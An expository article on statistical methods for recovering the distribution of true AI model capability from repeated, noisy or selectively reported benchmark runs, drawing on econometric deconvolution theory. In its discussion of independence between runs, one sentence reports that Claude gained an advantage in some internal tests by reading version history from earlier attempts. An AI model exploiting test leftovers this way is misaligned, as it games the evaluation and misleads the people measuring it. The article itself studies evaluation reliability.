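# Recovering the distribution of true model capability from repeated benchmark runs

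## What repeated runs measure, and which distribution is being recovered

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, and a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use it to measure what an AI model can do. A run is one complete pass of a model through all the items, and it gives one score, usually the percentage of items the model got right. The same model rarely gets the same score twice. Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov (2026), in *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation*, gave a small Qwen language model the same 83 problems from the AMC, a mathematics competition for American school students, under three random seeds (the numbers from which a computer's random number generator starts). The model's weights, the prompt and the marking stayed the same. The scores were 66.0, 67.2 and 65.7, even though each was an average over 32 attempts at every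 problem, or 2,656 attempts in all.

For one model, the obvious way to reduce the effect of luck is to average more runs. It is harder to recover how underlying scores are distributed across many models or items when every measurement includes some luck. Economists met the same problem in data on auctions and wages. They proved that repeated noisy measurements can be used to recover the underlying distribution without any assumption about its shape, provided that the noise meets certain conditions, and that two ranked measurements are sometimes enough. These theorems seem well suited to benchmark scores, but applying them there is an extrapolation from another field and works only as far as benchmark noise meets the conditions.

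### Why two runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoder picks one, usually at random. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write the output as a function of those probabilities and the state of the random number generator. If both are fixed, along with the model, its input, the decoding rule and the numerical environment, the output is the same every time. A different random seed may change the token picked at any step, and the model then continues from different text.

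Temperature controls how often the decoder picks a token other than the most probable one. Repeated runs can differ even at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable token. In 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that 1,000 completions of one prompt about Richard Feynman, all at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. The completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

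This variation arises because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of a sum. That order depends partly on the batch size, the number of requests a server is processing together, which changes with other users' activity. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the final step, in which a last-digit difference flips the ranking of two nearly tied tokens. When Thinking Machines rewrote the routines so that the order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 completions matched, but the model ran more slowly. People who rent a model over the internet mostly lack that option, and Hydari and Iqbal note that a seed usually cannot remove this kind of variation from a managed service.

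Agents add more sources of variation between runs. An agent is a program in which a model calls tools, reads what they return and acts again, often for hundreds of steps. Web pages and databases change between runs, and sometimes a request times out and the program retries. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two runs on the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to follow different strategies, even at temperature zero. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, scores for three runs of one task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, even though the software was reset to an identical state before each run.

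Some of the variation has little to do with the model. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, moved to a flat eight-hour limit per task and recalibrated processor and memory allowances because timeouts and errors had been adding noise to the scores. Marking can also vary when a language model does it. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) used one to mark a hard general-knowledge exam, and they concede that the marker may have caused some of the instability they measured.

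### True score and run error

All this luck can go into one term. Call the thing under measurement a unit; for now it is one model on one benchmark. Its true score T is the average it would get over endlessly many runs under a stated set-up. The run error ε is whatever separates a particular run from that average. For two runs of the same unit,

X₁ = T + ε₁
X₂ = T + ε₂

where X₁ and X₂ are the recorded scores. Neither T nor the errors are ever visible on their own. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the score on a single question in the same way, as a mean for that question plus a random part that averages zero.

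Because T is defined as the long-run average, the run errors average zero for every unit. The definition guarantees nothing else about the errors, which can still vary much more for some units than for others. The additive error model that the theorems need therefore includes an assumption beyond the equation, that the run error ε is independent of the true score T. This means that knowing T gives no information about the size or direction of ε.

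Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from answering the same questions again, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Run error is prediction noise, because the items stay fixed across runs. A different set of 83 AMC problems would give the Qwen model a different true score, and rerunning the old set would not show how different. Wang also points out that independent repeated measurements are at least possible with models, because a model can answer afresh, unlike a person who remembers taking the test before.

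### The set-up is part of the true score

The true score describes a model in a particular set-up, whereas "capability" often means the best the model could do with good prompting and good tools. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, lists the components of a set-up: the prompt, the sampling settings, the scaffold (the software that gives an agent its tools and runs its loop), the environment, the marking, and the company that serves the model. On SWE-bench Verified, changing only the scaffold shifted scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

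Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives a starker example. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results. A researcher then found that the marking rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive scaffold, the score was 95%. Run error can explain very little of that gap. A hundred more runs under the old set-up would presumably have averaged close to 42%, with little uncertainty, because removing run noise does not correct for marking errors, flawed tasks or a restrictive scaffold.

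Set-ups can also change unintentionally, because outside software changes after a benchmark's release. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Fixing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether old runs only need re-marking, because the marking changed, or no longer count, because the tasks, prompts, tools or resources changed. Runs from before and after such a change do not share a T, so pooling them would treat a change in the test as noise.

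Lowering the temperature reduces run noise, but it also changes the distribution being measured. Miller gives the example of true/false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly, at ordinary temperature, is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its favoured answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. This removes the run noise but triples the variance of the chances across questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. In a second example, where the chances are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the average score also rises, from 2/3 to 3/4.

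### A distribution over what?

The Qwen model has one true score on those 83 problems under that set-up. The three runs suggest that it is near their mean, 66.3. More runs would give a more precise estimate and show how the run errors spread, but recovering a distribution of true scores requires many units, each with its own true score and at least two recorded runs (or two ranked ones). At least three choices of unit are sensible, and each suits a different question.

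One distribution to recover is that of a model's success probabilities across benchmark items, where each probability is the chance that the model passes the item on one attempt. This distribution is much more informative than its average. Suppose two models both score 66%, but one solves 66% of the items every time and the rest never, while the other has a 66% chance on every item. With five attempts per item, the first model still solves 66% of the items at least once, while the second solves 99.5%. If all five attempts must succeed, the first stays at 66% and the second falls to about 13%. This distribution is therefore the one to recover when studying reliability or the benefit of more attempts.

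Gkountouras and colleagues give a rough picture of the distribution for the Qwen model. They sorted the 83 problems by how often the model solved them in one evaluation, then looked at the results for the same problems in a separate evaluation.

| Success rate in the first evaluation | Problems | Average, first evaluation | Average, second evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 10 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
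| Up to 25% | 11 | 11.6% | 11.4% |
| 25% to 50% | 7 | 40.2% | 40.6% |
| 50% to 75% | 7 | 62.9% | 50.9% |
| Above 75% | 48 | 98.6% | 97.7% |

Most problems have success rates near one end of the range or the other. A bell curve fitted to these data would peak where there are hardly any problems, which is a good reason to use a method that assumes no particular shape. The fourth row shows why the raw success rates need correcting. Its seven problems looked moderately easy at first, but their success rate was twelve points lower the second time, probably in part because the sorting had selected some problems on which the model got lucky.

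The second choice of unit is a trained checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. Training involves chance too, so the same recipe under several training seeds gives several checkpoints with different true scores. Somebody about to follow the recipe can use the distribution of those scores to estimate what they are likely to get and to judge whether the published result could have been a lucky draw. Gkountouras and colleagues trained three times with an identical configuration and scored 76.4, 75.7 and 75.8 on the AMC problems. When they ran one trained checkpoint three times, without retraining, it scored 76.5, 76.9 and 76.7, so run error could account for a fair part of the differences between the three trainings. Separating run error from differences in true score requires at least two runs of every checkpoint.

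Whether a source of variation counts as noise depends on this choice. Wang lists training seeds and training steps among the possible sources of prediction noise, which is reasonable when comparing two training methods. But someone who wants the distribution over checkpoints is trying to measure that same variation.

The third choice is a distribution over models. Potatmitis and colleagues ran 12 models 30 times each on six tasks, and average scores ranged from 0.23 for DeepSeek R1 to 0.76 for Gemini 3 Flash. With a distribution of true scores over models, a reader could estimate what share of a field really clears some threshold, or how much luck contributed to the top leaderboard positions. But the field is hard to define. The researchers picked those 12 models to cover seven providers and three tiers of capability, so a distribution recovered from them would reflect that selection as much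 as the state of AI.

No choice is best in every respect. There are many items, but one attempt at an item gives only a pass or fail, which fits the additive model poorly. Whole-benchmark scores fit it better, but there are few models. Checkpoints fall in between, if one has the resources to train enough of them.

### Ranked scores and identification

Some papers don't report every run's score. Bjarnason and colleagues give only the mean, lowest and highest of ten runs for each agent; for one agent, these are 31.4%, 28.8% and 32.4%. The lowest and highest are order statistics, which are scores at a given rank among several runs of the same unit. They need different handling from an ordinary run, because the best of ten overstates the true score on average even when the run errors average zero.

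Whether ranked or complete records are enough to recover the distribution is a question of identification. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of how econometrics uses the term, starts from what one could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand. A quantity is identified if that knowledge and the model's assumptions leave only one possible value for it. Here the quantity is a pair of distributions, one of true scores and one of run errors, and it is identified if no other pair could have produced the same data.

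One run per unit fails this test. Suppose true scores and run errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points. Their variances add (9 + 16 = 25), so the recorded scores have a standard deviation of 5. If the two standard deviations were swapped, the recorded scores would have the same distribution, and adding more units would not distinguish the two cases. A second run of each unit would. The errors of the two runs are independent, so the covariance between first and second runs comes only from the true score T and equals its variance, which is 9 in the first case and 16 in the second. Kotlarski's lemma extends this from the variance to the whole shape of the distribution.

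Even then, the recorded scores alone don't determine the level of the true scores, because adding five points to every true score and subtracting five from every error would leave the recorded scores unchanged. Defining the true score as the long-run average rules this out, because the errors then average zero. We still have to assume that the recorded runs are typical of the stated set-up. If the server was dropping requests during every run, the data would look the same as data from weaker models run when the server was working properly.

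Identification comes before estimation and does not guarantee a good estimate from the available data. Two runs per checkpoint may identify the distribution over checkpoints, but three checkpoints are far too few to estimate it well. The number of units, here checkpoints, has to grow, but the number of runs per unit can stay at two, which makes these results attractive when runs are expensive.

Benchmarks may not meet these conditions. Run errors must be independent of the true score, but scores can't exceed 100%, so a run can be five points too high for a model with a true score of 50% but not for one at 98%. On a single pass-or-fail item, the true score fully determines the two possible errors, which in Miller's formula are 1 − x and −x, where x is the probability of success. Errors must also be independent between runs of the same unit. Anthropic warns that leftover files or memory limits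 can make several attempts fail together, and reports that in some internal tests Claude gained an advantage by reading the version history from earlier attempts. Finally, the error must add to the true score, but some errors multiply it. If timeouts remove a tenth of the items a model would have solved, a model at 80% loses eight points and a model at 20% loses two.

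## Recovering the distribution when every run is recorded

If run errors meet the conditions and the records keep every run's score, two runs per unit are enough to recover the whole distribution of true scores. The proof goes back to a lemma in Kotlarski (1967), *On Characterizing the Gamma and the Normal Distribution*, which concerned ratios of random quantities rather than measurement. Kotlarski showed that if A, B and C are independent, the joint distribution of A − C and B − C determines the distribution of each quantity, except that all three may shift by the same amount. He added that the result also holds for sums, and two runs of one unit are sums of this kind, T + ε₁ and T + ε₂.

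Li and Vuong (1998), in *Nonparametric Estimation of the Measurement Error Model Using Multiple Indicators*, brought the lemma into econometrics and built an estimator on it. Evdokimov and White (2011), in *Some Extensions of a Lemma of Kotlarski*, give the version that economists use, which has three assumptions:

- The true score T and the run errors ε₁ and ε₂ are mutually independent.
- The error ε₁ averages zero, and the scores have finite averages.
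- The characteristic functions of T, ε₁ and ε₂ are never zero. (This condition is technical, and weaker ones can replace it.)

The joint distribution of the recorded pairs (X₁, X₂) then determines the distributions of T, ε₁ and ε₂. These distributions need not be normal or symmetric, and the two errors can have different distributions.

### An example with two groups

Suppose a training recipe produces a checkpoint whose true score is 60 with probability 0.8 and 75 with probability 0.2. The true scores have a mean of 63 and a variance of 0.8 × 3² + 0.2 × 12² = 36. Run errors have mean 0 and variance 9, but the shape of their distribution is unknown.

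Single runs have a variance of 45. As before, the covariance between two runs of the same checkpoint gives the variance of the true scores, 36, and leaves 9 for the errors. The same trick works for skewness. The third central moment of the true scores, the average of (T − 63)³, is 0.8 × (−3)³ + 0.2 × 12³ = 324. Single runs would give 324 plus whatever skew the errors have. With two runs one can instead average (X₁ − 63)²(X₂ − 63). Writing D for T − 63, this product expands to

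D³ + 2D²ε₁ + Dε₁² + D²ε₂ + 2Dε₁ε₂ + ε₁²ε₂

Every term after D³ contains a factor that averages zero and is independent of the rest of the term, so each of those terms averages zero. The answer is therefore 324 whatever the shape of the error distribution.

The fourth moment takes one extra step. The average of (X₁ − 63)³(X₂ − 63) is 5,184, of which 3 × 36 × 9 = 972 comes from the errors. We already know both variances, so we can subtract the 972 to get the true fourth moment, 4,212. For any distribution, the variance times the fourth central moment is at least the cube of the variance plus the square of the third moment, and the two sides are equal only if the distribution has exactly two values. Here both sides equal 151,632, so we can infer from the pairs of runs that there are two groups of checkpoints, without assuming it beforehand. The mean, variance and third moment then place the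 groups at 60 and 75 in the proportions 80 to 20.

### The general formula

Most distributions need more than four moments to pin them down. A characteristic function deals with all of them at once. For the true scores it is

φ(t) = E[exp(itT)]

where E stands for the average over units and i is the square root of −1. Since exp(itT) equals cos(tT) + i sin(tT), φ(t) is the average height of a pair of waves at the places where the true scores lie, and t is the frequency of the waves. Two facts make it useful. Different distributions always have different characteristic functions, and the characteristic function of a sum of independent quantities is the product of their separate ones. In the example, φ(t) is 0.8 exp(60it) + 0.2 exp(75it).

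The formula that recovers φ from pairs of runs is

φ(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ E[iX₁ exp(iuX₂)] / E[exp(iuX₂)] du )

Everything on the right-hand side concerns recorded scores. Chen and Zhang (2022), in *Faster Uniform Convergence Rates for Deconvolution Estimators From Repeated Measurements*, set out the algebra behind it, which is short. Take the denominator first. X₂ is T + ε₂, and T and ε₂ are independent, so

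E[exp(iuX₂)] = φ(u)ψ(u)

where ψ is the characteristic function of ε₂. In the numerator, replacing X₁ with T + ε₁ gives two terms:

E[iX₁ exp(iuX₂)] = E[iT exp(iuT)] ψ(u) + i E[ε₁] φ(u)ψ(u)

The factor ψ(u) comes out of both terms because ε₂ is independent of T and ε₁. The mean of ε₁ comes out of the last term because ε₁ is independent of T and ε₂. That mean is zero, so the last term disappears. As for E[iT exp(iuT)], it is the derivative φ′(u), because differentiating exp(iuT) with respect to u brings down a factor of iT. The ratio is therefore

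φ′(u)ψ(u) / φ(u)ψ(u) = φ′(u) / φ(u)

and the errors have cancelled. What is left is the derivative of log φ(u). Integrating it from 0 to t gives log φ(t), since φ(0) is always 1, and the exponential undoes the logarithm. Dividing E[exp(itX₂)] by φ(t) then gives ψ(t), and with it the distribution of the errors. The moments of the example are still in there: near u = 0 the ratio is 63i − 36u − 162iu², whose coefficients come from the mean, the variance and half the third moment.

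### What the assumptions do

The derivation makes different assumptions about the errors in the two runs. The error ε₁ only has to average zero at every combination of T and ε₂. This holds if the runs are independent of each other, because the true score is defined as a long-run average. The error ε₂ must be fully independent of T, because otherwise ψ(u) would not come out as a common factor. If both runs come from the same set-up, choosing which one to use as X₂ does not make this condition easier to meet.

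Suppose the error variance were 10 for the checkpoints at 60 and 5 for those at 75, which still averages 9. The covariance would still be 36, but the cross-moment for skewness would be 312 instead of 324, because Dε₁² would no longer average zero. Mild violations like this one distort the result only slightly. The distortion grows with the size of the errors, so it is smaller for averages of many runs.

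Only the mean of ε₁ has to be fixed. If ε₁ averaged c instead of zero, the ratio would gain a term ic, and the recovered distribution would be c points too high. The mean of ε₂ cancels along with the rest of ψ. A marker that took two points off the second run in each pair would therefore not affect the recovered distribution, provided those runs were used as X₂.

The remaining condition is that the characteristic functions are never zero. Without it, the formula may divide by zero. Zeros occur easily; for example, φ would be zero at a frequency of about 0.21 if the two groups of checkpoints were equally large. Kotlarski showed that the condition cannot simply be dropped. In his counterexample, the errors' characteristic functions are zero at every frequency above 1, and two different distributions of the common component give identical data because the errors remove the frequencies at which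 the two differ.

Zeros of the characteristic functions don't seem to be a problem for benchmarks. Evdokimov and White proved that the distributions are still identified, regardless of these zeros, when ε₁ has tails no thicker than exponential. Percentage scores meet this condition because they lie between 0 and 100, so their errors are bounded. Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024), in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*, reached a similar result by restricting the tails of the true scores instead, and true percentage scores are also bounded. The main concern for benchmarks is whether the independence assumption holds.

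### Sorted records

Some records list a unit's scores from lowest to highest and drop the order of the runs. If every score is there and the errors all have the same distribution, sorting loses no information about the distributions. The pair (64, 58) is as likely as (58, 64), so one can toss a coin for each unit to decide which score to call X₁. The shuffled pairs have the same joint distribution as the original ones, so the formula applies to them. With more runs, one would shuffle all of a unit's scores. The order would matter if the runs had different error distributions, for example because the later ones used a busier server.

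Skipping the shuffle is a mistake, though, because the lower and higher of two independent errors are correlated. With normal errors of variance 9, their covariance is 9/π, or about 2.9, so treating the lower scores as X₁ and the higher ones as X₂ would put the variance of the true scores at 38.9 instead of 36. Shuffling isn't possible when some of the ranks are missing, so Luo (2026), in *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics*, needs a different argument for that case.

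### Estimating from a limited number of units

Identification assumes unlimited data. With n units, Li and Vuong's estimator replaces each expectation in the formula with an average over the units. At each frequency u, it divides the average of iX₁ exp(iuX₂) by the average of exp(iuX₂). Integrating this ratio from 0 to t and taking the exponential gives an estimate of φ(t). A standard inverse transform then turns the estimate of φ into a density, a curve showing how the true scores are spread.

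The inverse transform must leave out high frequencies, because the estimate of φ is too noisy to use there. A wave of frequency u repeats every 2π/u points, so low frequencies describe the broad shape of the distribution and high frequencies describe its fine detail, which errors blur most. For normal errors with a standard deviation of 3, ψ(u) is exp(−4.5u²). At a frequency of 1, which corresponds to detail about six points across, ψ(u) is 0.011, and the denominator, φ(u)ψ(u), is smaller still. The estimator replaces this denominator with an average over units, and with 1,000 units that average has a chance error of about 1/√1000, or 0.03, so it is mostly noise. Because the formula integrates from zero, a large error in the ratio at one frequency carries over to the estimate at all higher ones.

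Bringing the chance error down to 0.011 would take about 8,100 units. For detail half as wide, at a frequency of 2, it would take about four quadrillion. Increasing the number of runs per unit requires far fewer runs in total. Averaging nine runs cuts the standard deviation of the errors from 3 to 1, and 55 units then achieve the same balance at a frequency of 2. Each unit needs two such averages, or 18 runs, which makes 990 runs in total. Two runs per unit are enough for identification but may be a poor use of a fixed total number of runs.

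Comte and Kappus (2014), in *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors*, made the estimator more stable by never letting the size of the denominator fall below 1/√n and by capping the size of the estimated φ at 1, which no true characteristic function exceeds. They also worked out how fast the estimate improves as n grows, which depends on smoothness, meaning how quickly a characteristic function falls towards zero. Normal distributions are "supersmooth" because their characteristic functions fall exponentially or faster. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and longer tails, is "ordinary smooth" because its characteristic function falls only like a power of the frequency. The table gives the rate at which the expected squared error of the density shrinks, with the error added up over all scores. The rates come from applying the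 published formulas to these two shapes, assuming that all moments are finite, and leave out logarithmic factors where the main term is a power of n.

| True scores | Run errors | Li and Vuong | Comte and Kappus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | Laplace | n^(−1/8) | close to n^(−1/3) |
| Normal | Laplace | n^(−1/3) | close to n^(−1) |
| Laplace | Normal | (log n)^(−3/2) | (log n)^(−3/2) |

Li and Vuong proved their rates only for bounded distributions, so their column shows the rates that the same degree of smoothness would give. In the top row, halving the squared error takes 256 times as many units at their rate and eight times as many at the newer one. In the bottom row, someone with 1,000 units would need about 58,000 to halve the squared error and about 36 million to halve it again. Run errors on a benchmark with many items are sums of many small random effects, so they are probably closer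 to normal than to Laplace.

Later work has improved some of these rates. *On the Uniform Convergence of Deconvolution Estimators from Repeated Measurements*, by Kurisu and Otsu, bounds the largest error anywhere on the curve rather than the total error, without assuming bounded scores. Chen and Zhang then proved faster rates for the same estimators. They also proposed a variant that treats X₁ and X₁ − X₂ as two measurements of ε₁ and recovers the distribution of the errors first. This variant can converge much faster when the true scores are supersmooth and the errors are not.

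*On deconvolution with repeated measurements* (2008) uses a simpler method for symmetric errors. The true score cancels in the difference X₁ − X₂, so if the errors are symmetric and share a distribution, the difference has characteristic function ψ(t)². Its square root is ψ, provided that ψ stays positive, and dividing the characteristic function of the scores by ψ gives φ. However, errors are unlikely to be symmetric close to the 100% ceiling.

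Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues showed that when true scores are bounded and the noise is unrestricted apart from independence and some mild regularity, no estimator can guarantee a squared error that shrinks faster than a power of (log log n)/(log n), where n is the number of units. Going from a thousand units to a million cuts the square of that quantity by little more than half. This limit applies to the worst case, and in their simulations their own estimator did surprisingly well with 500 units.

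The number of units needed depends on how fine a feature one hopes to see. The two groups of checkpoints in the example are 15 points apart and show up at frequencies below about 0.4, where normal errors leave nearly half the signal or more. A few hundred checkpoints would probably reveal two humps. If the groups were three points apart, they would look like one hump with any number of checkpoints anyone could afford to train. Only items regularly come in such large numbers, and they fit the additive model worst.

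### Confidence bands

An estimated curve needs error bounds, and the bootstrap does not give reliable ones here. Applied economists long used it anyway, resampling their units, re-estimating the curve each time and measuring the spread, though nobody had proved that this works. Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2018), in *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity*, simulated normal true scores with normal errors half as spread out, the same ratio as in the example. At the centre of the distribution, 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true density 82% of the time with 1,000 units and 74% with 4,000. For true scores with heavier tails, the figures were 40% and 17%. Coverage gets worse with more data, presumably because the intervals shrink faster than the curve's bias.

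Their alternative, which they published as Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2021), in *Robust inference in deconvolution*, avoids the division altogether. Multiplying out the formula gives a condition that the correct φ must satisfy at every frequency t:

E[(iX₁φ(t) − φ′(t)) exp(itX₂)] = 0

The user proposes a candidate density, computes its φ, and tests whether the data are compatible with the condition over a grid of frequencies. The confidence band covers all the candidates that pass. Because the method doesn't divide by small numbers, it also works when characteristic functions have zeros. It requires a limit on how rough the candidates may be, which the user has to choose or estimate.

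The bands are valid but wide. In one typical setting from the simulations with normal true scores, their average width was 0.26 for 250 units, 0.20 for 500 and 0.14 for 1,000. The true curve peaks at 0.40, so with 250 units the band is about two thirds as wide as the curve is tall. A band that wide would rule out some shapes but would not answer most interesting questions.

One can also estimate the error distribution separately. Kato and Sasaki (2016), in *Uniform confidence bands in deconvolution with unknown error distribution*, construct confidence bands for the case in which a sample of pure errors is available, mainly for ordinary smooth errors. For benchmarks, one might approximate such a sample by running one checkpoint that takes little compute several hundred times and subtracting its average score. Every other checkpoint would then need only one run. This approach depends heavily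 on independence, since it assumes that the errors of one checkpoint are typical of all the others.

### Correcting averages of many runs

When each unit has more than a few runs, most people would average them and look at the spread of the averages. The averages still contain some luck, so they are spread more widely than true capability. Jochmans and Weidner (2018) keep this approach and correct its bias in *Inference on a Distribution from Noisy Draws*.

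Let F(x) be the share of units with true scores of at most x, and let m be the number of runs per unit. Jochmans and Weidner showed that the expected share of units with average scores of at most x differs from F(x) by b(x)/m plus much smaller terms, where b(x) is half the slope at x of the product of the error variance and the density of true scores. Random error moves averages both up and down, but more units leave crowded regions than enter them, so the tails contain more units than they would if scores had no error.

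If the checkpoints' true scores followed a normal distribution instead of forming two groups, with the same mean of 63, standard deviation of 6 and error variance of 9, 2.28% of checkpoints would have true scores above 75. The share above 75 would be 2.97% among two-run averages and 3.68% among single runs. Counting checkpoints above 75 from two-run averages would therefore overstate their number by about 30%.

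The easiest correction is a jackknife, a method that compares estimates from all the data with estimates from parts of it. Each unit's runs are split into two halves, and the distribution of averages is computed in each half. Halving the number of runs doubles the bias, so doubling the full-data estimate and subtracting the mean of the two half-data estimates removes the b(x)/m term. In the example, 2 × 2.97 − 3.68 gives about 2.3%, which matches the true value to one decimal place. An analytic version estimates b(x) directly from the averages and the variance of each unit's runs.

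Jochmans and Weidner's method lets the error variance depend on the true score, which Kotlarski's lemma does not allow. This is a considerable advantage for benchmarks, because errors must shrink as a model approaches 100%. The method worked even when success probabilities were estimated from five or ten pass-or-fail outcomes. However, it requires the true scores to have a smooth density, which rules out the two-group example, and its correction is only approximate for any fixed number of runs. The remaining bias shrinks with 1/m². For valid confidence intervals, it must be small relative to the sampling error, which shrinks with 1/√n, so n/m⁴ must be small. Without the correction, n/m² would have to be small, which is much harder to achieve.

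Their simulations used very noisy data, in which one measurement had five times the variance of the true values. With 200 units and five measurements each, they tested the true value of F at its lowest decile. A test that should reject 5% of the time rejected in 93% of simulations without the correction and in 5.4% with it. Elsewhere in the distribution, the corrected tests still rejected up to 10% of the time. Adding units made the uncorrected tests worse, because a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the wrong distribution.

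A popular alternative is shrinkage, which pulls each unit's average towards the overall mean in proportion to how noisy it is. This estimates individual units better but estimates the distribution poorly. In the normal example, the true scores have a variance of 36 and the two-run averages have a variance of 40.5. The shrunken averages have a variance of only 32, so they understate the spread by nearly as much as the two-run averages overstate it.

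Whether the correction is worth making depends on the numbers of units and runs. For the 12 models that Potatmitis and colleagues ran 30 times each, n/m² is about 0.01, so the error left in the averages hardly matters and the raw distribution is good enough. The uncertainty comes almost entirely from having so few models. With 1,000 units and two runs each, n/m⁴ is above 60, and the theory supports the correction only if the errors are small to begin with. Kotlarski's formula is the better choice for such data if the errors are independent of the true scores.

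## Recovering the distribution when only the best or other ranked runs are recorded

Published results often leave out most of the runs behind them. A developer may run a model several times and report the best score, or test several versions and submit the best one. Either way, the reported score is partly luck. Bjarnason and colleagues tested coding agents whose single-run scores varied over a range of 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent, so the best run would typically beat the average by one to three points. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), which ran each model with 16 random seeds, some small models matched or beat larger ones when they had a favourable seed.

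Shuffling, which makes up for a lost run order, does not help when some of the scores are missing.

### Choosing among runs and choosing among variants

The best-documented case of selective reporting concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The votes determine each model's Arena score. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants on the site and published a score only for the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, Google tested 10 private variants and Meta tested 27, just before Meta released Llama 4.

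To measure the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues submitted one checkpoint, Aya-Vision-8B, as two separate entries. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores for the identical entries have overlapping confidence intervals and differ by no more than the expected noise. That is right, but anyone who can publish the higher of two noisy scores still gains on average. The margins of error were about ±21 points. If these are 95% intervals, the errors have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the higher-scoring of two equally good entries would score about 6 points too high on average.

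How much companies gained in practice is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated the choice among variants, but their paper reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. The largest of 50 normal errors averages 2.25 standard deviations above zero, so an 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. LMArena also promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. New votes dilute the bias because they played no part in the selection. On a fixed benchmark, a developer could get the same benefit by rerunning the winning variant and reporting only the new runs.

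A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, raised the more basic objection that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping people find the better variant is part of a benchmark's job. The distinction matters because the theorems on ranked scores assume that all runs of a unit have the same true score, which holds for repeated runs of one checkpoint but not for runs of different variants. One could instead treat the whole family of variants as the unit, with the family's average as its true score and the differences between variants as error. The correction would then recover the family's average, which is probably lower than the true score of the variant that the company released.

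Leaderboards add another kind of selection, because the model in first place was probably lucky even if every developer reported a single run. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated this effect by drawing random samples of a benchmark's tasks and ranking the models again on each sample. They measured how far the score of each sample's top model exceeded that model's score on the full benchmark, then scaled the result to the full number of tasks. Over 14 leaderboards, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. On SWE-bench Verified it was 0.90 points, which is more than seven of the 13 increases in the record during 2025. The method corrects for luck in the choice of tasks, but Xu and colleagues note that variation between runs and selective reporting need separate treatment.

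### Why the two-run formula fails

Economists have long worked with data that record only some ranks. In an ascending auction, the price stops rising when only one bidder remains, so nobody learns the most the winner would have paid. One American survey of job offers records only the best three for people who received more than three. In *Deconvolution from two order statistics*, Cho, Luo and Xiao (2024) treat both as repeated measurements with some ranks missing. In the auction, each bidder's valuation is the item's common value plus a personal component, which corresponds to the run error.

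For a benchmark, suppose that each unit had n runs and that the record keeps two of the scores, a lower one L and a higher one H, whose ranks are known. They might be the second best and the best. Ranking the scores of one unit also ranks its errors, because the true score T is the same for all of them. So

L = T + a
H = T + b

where a and b are the errors at those two ranks. This looks like the model for two ordinary runs, but a and b are dependent even if the runs were independent. If the second-best error is +4 points, the best error must be at least +4.

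Kotlarski's lemma requires the two errors to be independent. In the formula based on it, the error in one run dropped out because it averaged zero whatever the error in the other. When H and L replace the two runs, an extra term remains, E[b exp(iua)] / E[exp(iua)], which changes with the frequency u because b tends to be large when a is. Centring the errors at zero would not remove this term. Treating L and H as ordinary runs would overstate the spread of the true scores, just as using sorted pairs without shuffling them would.

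One ranked score per unit is not enough to recover the distribution of true scores, for the same reason that one ordinary run is not. It may be enough if the number of runs varies between units for reasons unrelated to their true scores. Cho and colleagues mention earlier work on auctions that used variation in the number of bidders in this way.

### Why the gap alone is not enough

The spacing H − L equals b − a, so the true score cancels and only the errors remain. If the distribution of the spacings determined the distribution of the errors, one could work out the distribution of a, the error in the lower score, and divide its effect out of the distribution of the lower scores.

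In 1972 the statistician H. J. Rossberg showed that this fails. Take two runs with exponential errors, which start at zero and exceed x with probability exp(−x). (Here the errors are measured from their lowest possible value, and one can shift them to average zero afterwards.) The spacing between the two runs then also has an exponential distribution. Rossberg found infinitely many other error distributions that give exactly the same spacings. In one of them, an error exceeds x with probability

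exp(−x) × [1 + (1 − cos 2πx)/π²]

Its density is the exponential density multiplied by a periodic factor that has period 1 and varies between about 0.46 and 1.75. This factor cannot be detected from the recorded spacings, however many there are.

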